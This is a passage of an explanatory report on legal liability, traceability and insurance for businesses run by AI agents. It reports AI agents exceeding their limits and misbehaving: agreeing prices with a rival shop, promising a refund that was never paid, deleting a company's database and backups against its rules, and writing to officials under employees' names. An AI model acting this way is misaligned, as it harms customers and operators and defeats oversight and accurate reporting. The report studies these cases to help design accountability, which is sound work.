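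The refund is the simpler claim. The shop sold the customer a faulty lamp, so she can demand her $60 back whatever anyone intended. Fraud would be harder to prove, since it requires a person who knew the promise was false or made it recklessly. But California's unfair-competition law doesn't require intent, and public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, which could come to $250,000 if the agent had cheated 100 customers.

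The price agreement is the more expensive problem. Customers overpaid $4 on each of 1,200 candles, or $4,800 in total. Federal antitrust law triples this to $14,400 and adds the customers' legal costs. Either shop may have to pay the whole amount, including the part due to the other shop's sales, and federal law gives it no right to recover a share from the other shop.

| Party | What claimants would argue | What it would reply | Likely result |
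|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The agent acted for the shop, through the shop's account | Nobody at the shop agreed to anything | Liable for the refund, and probably for the prices |
| Developer | It knew that its models had done this in tests | It sells a general-purpose model, and the operator chose the task | Hard to hold liable for purely financial losses |
| Harness supplier | Its software let the agent promise refunds without tracking them | The operator chose the permissions | Depends on what it promised and controlled |
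| Payment firm | It processed the sale | Nobody instructed it to send a refund | Not liable, though the customer's bank may reverse the charge |

The operator's reply is strongest on the prices, because price-fixing requires an agreement and no person at the shop made one. But US courts have long held companies responsible for employees who break antitrust law against orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction even though its purchasing agent had ignored instructions not to take part in a boycott. A court could reason that a business should not escape liability by replacing the purchasing agent with software. The rule that a user's intention is enough for a software-made contract supports the same conclusion, although it was written for contracts. The owner herself is unlikely to be convicted of a crime if she knew nothing.

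She would be in a much worse position if she had read the email to the rival and let the agreement stand. Leaving the log unread to avoid that risk would be a bad strategy, because ignorance wouldn't protect the shop from the civil claims, and deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge in a criminal case.

The developer could be liable if it promised operators that its model would obey competition law. Otherwise, its contract with the operator probably disclaims liability for this kind of loss, and US product liability law, like the EU directive, mostly excludes purely financial harm.

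The harness supplier faces greater legal risk. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the hiring-software case, a federal court accepted in 2024 that a supplier could be directly liable as an employer's agent because its software did part of the employer's job. Since January 2026, California has also banned using or supplying a shared pricing algorithm as part of a price-fixing conspiracy. A supplier whose software used data from each of the two candle shops to set the other's prices would be at risk under that law.

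Even if the supplier was partly at fault, the operator may recover little from it. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance report that says standard contracts with AI suppliers cap damages at 12 months of fees. For an operator paying $200 a month, the cap would be $2,400, a sixth of the antitrust damages.

### Where liability should fall

The case for making the operator liable is that customers know whom to sue, and that the operator chose the agent's goal, accounts and limits and earns the profit. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue, in an essay summarised by Heaton, that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. But a small shop can't inspect or retrain a model, so making it pay does little to fix a fault that thousands of shops share.

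The developer can correct such a fault for everyone at once. But if it had to pay for every shop's losses, it would have to supervise every shop or refuse to serve them, and it can't know what a candle should cost in San Francisco. Ferguson took a similar position in 2024, when he objected to an FTC case against the writing tool Rytr. In his view, a company isn't liable just because customers could misuse its product, but it may be if it knows or has reason to know that they will.

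Liability can be divided according to how much control each party had, to hold responsible those who could have prevented the harm. Brinsa distinguishes between the developer, the company that deploys the agent, and the user who gives it a task. His example is PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 a programming agent there found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database and its backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent safety rules but left the key where the agent could access it, and the cloud provider's system didn't require a second confirmation. The model broke the rules, so its developer arguably shares some of the blame.

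The drawback is the cost of working out each company's share, which could take experts months and makes no sense for a $60 refund. California's rule for shared fault in injury and negligence cases avoids some of this cost, because a claimant can generally collect all of her financial losses from any one defendant, and the defendants then have to divide the bill among themselves.

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, is an adequate standard if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. Suppose a careful operator's agent still wrongly withholds one refund in 1,000, and the average refund is $60. Under a pure negligence rule, the customer loses the $60, whereas under strict liability the operator pays it, at an average cost of 6 cents per refund. For small, regular losses like these, strict liability seems better, because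 the operator can add the 6 cents to its prices and the customer can't protect herself.

Making the AI a legal person would let people sue the agent itself. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering this status for the most sophisticated robots, and in 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it. The idea isn't absurd, since a company is also a legal person without a body. But if the candle shop's agent were a legal person with $5,000 in its account, customers owed $14,400 would be $9,400 short, and the owner could start again with a new agent. Fines would also work badly on a model that doesn't need the money. Utah has banned its courts and agencies from recognising AI systems as legal persons.

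### Kolt and his critics

*Governing AI Agents* (Noam Kolt, 2025) is the most developed attempt to apply older law to these questions. It draws on agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. Here the principal is the operator. Kolt identifies three problems that also arise with human agents. The agent may know things the principal doesn't, such as that it never sent a refund. The limits of its authority may be unclear, since an instruction like "run the shop" could cover a lot. It may also fail to act in the principal's interest.

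When agents are people, businesses usually handle these problems through pay, supervision and punishment. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions nobody can fully explain. He wants new technical and legal systems that make AI agents' activity visible and settle who is liable for it.

*AI agent agency* objects that agency law is a poor fit for AI agents. A human agent owes loyalty to a principal, but trainers, hosting companies, service providers and users all impose rules on a model. An agent completely loyal to its operator would also be dangerous, because it would fix prices if the operator told it to. A related proposal is for developers to build "law-following" agents, which refuse illegal orders even from their operators. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), another legal scholar, Lior, has raised the problem of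 identifying who the principal is. The same review criticises this literature for relying on common law, the tradition of England and the United States, and leaving out other legal systems. That matters for Mona, because Sweden has a different tradition.

These objections weaken the comparison more than Kolt's conclusions. He uses agency law mainly for its concepts and vocabulary, and his doubts about punishing software are consistent with the critics' point that liability can't discipline a model directly. Liability can still discipline the companies around the model, as long as somebody can establish what happened.

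### Making responsibility traceable

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which show the people and systems dealing with an agent that it is an AI and which one it is. An identifier could link to the operator's name, so that a supplier who gets an abusive email knows whom to contact. A platform could also use identifiers to connect complaints about the same agent. The paper also discussed real-time monitoring and activity logs.

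No standard identifier for agents is in general use yet, and some companies have reasons to avoid one. The main reason is that websites can block agents they can identify, as Perplexity's refusal to label its assistant shows. Identifiers can also make it easier to track people through the agents they use. A shop can start with a simple version by having the harness add the business's name and a reference number to every message. This would have exposed Mona when it wrote to officials under employees' names.

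The log has to show who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied, as Zweifel-Keegan recommends. It should also record the exact model and the operator's instructions at the time, because several models have worked as Luna. The harness should store the log where the agent can't change it. In California, four years is a sensible minimum for keeping records of orders, prices and refunds, since customers generally have that long to sue over a written contract or price-fixing. Privacy law may require the operator to delete other personal data much sooner, but the operator must keep anything relevant once a lawsuit seems likely.

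Missing records can also count against the business. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada provided no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that any such evidence would not have helped it and accepted the customer's figure of about $380.

A named person should be responsible for the agent, with the authority to stop it and pay a small claim without asking anyone. Naming "the AI team" isn't enough, because a customer can't phone a team. Being named doesn't normally make that person liable for the company's debts, although the Hamm decision shows that directors can't always stay out of a case.

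After a serious mistake, this person should write an incident report within a day or two, while the log is easy to interpret. For the candle shop, it could read:

> "On 3 March the agent promised a customer a $60 refund and did not pay it. The harness had no list of open refunds. [Name] found the error on 9 March, paid the customer that day, checked all refunds since January and found two others unpaid. The harness now tracks every refund until the bank confirms it. The agent was running on [model name and version]."

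Public incident databases can't replace such reports. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store*, an AI-generated entry, counts the shop's financial losses as the harm, although the shop had been losing money long before the dismissal. It mentions only briefly that people were involved in the decision. A separate entry, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, covers the April events at the same shop. These entries help researchers find cases, but an operator or a court needs the original log.

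### Insurance

A small shop's ordinary business insurance may not cover losses the agent causes. In the United States, general liability insurance mainly pays for injuries, property damage, and certain harms such as defamation in advertising. It would not normally pay for the missing refund or the price agreement, even if a human manager had been responsible.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drew up a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, so an insurer might refuse a claim because an agent wrote one email in the dispute.

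Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once, whereas a careless shop manager causes only a few. Some sell separate cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI errors. Such policies depend on testing the system first, so a shop that changes models or permissions may have to tell the insurer.

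An operator should tell the insurer in writing what the agent can actually do, including hiring and making payments, and ask which claims the policy would cover. Leaving these powers out of the application could give the insurer a reason to cancel the policy. Negotiating with the software suppliers also makes sense. Goryachev reports that corporate buyers now demand an emergency stop, audit trails and advance notice of model changes. A small shop has less bargaining power, but it can choose a supplier that already offers these.

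### What Andon Labs' arrangement covers

Andon Labs employs the shop's staff itself, guarantees their pay and reviews serious decisions. Petersson told reporters that the company would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, according to The Next Web. This arrangement is good for employees because it gives them an employer they can sue.

Review works less well for problems that never reach the reviewers. Nobody stopped the rota with seven working days in a row or the weekend closures in time, because Luna didn't present either as a serious decision.

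Customers and suppliers get less protection than employees. After John Torous and Jill Noorily failed to buy anything at the counter in June, they spent about two weeks emailing Luna. Payment links failed, Luna's instructions contradicted each other, and the two mugs they eventually received were broken. Andon Labs was legally the seller and would have had to answer a claim, but few people sue over such a small purchase. A named person with the authority to replace the mugs would have been more useful to them than the right to sue.

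The arrangement also depends on Andon Labs being the operator. When somebody else runs a business on Pion, they take over the operator's responsibilities, and Andon Labs becomes the harness supplier. The new operator may have no staff to review dismissals and no money to pay wages if the business fails. Before such a business hires anyone, its contract with Andon Labs should specify who reviews the agent's decisions, who keeps the logs and who pays if the software fails.
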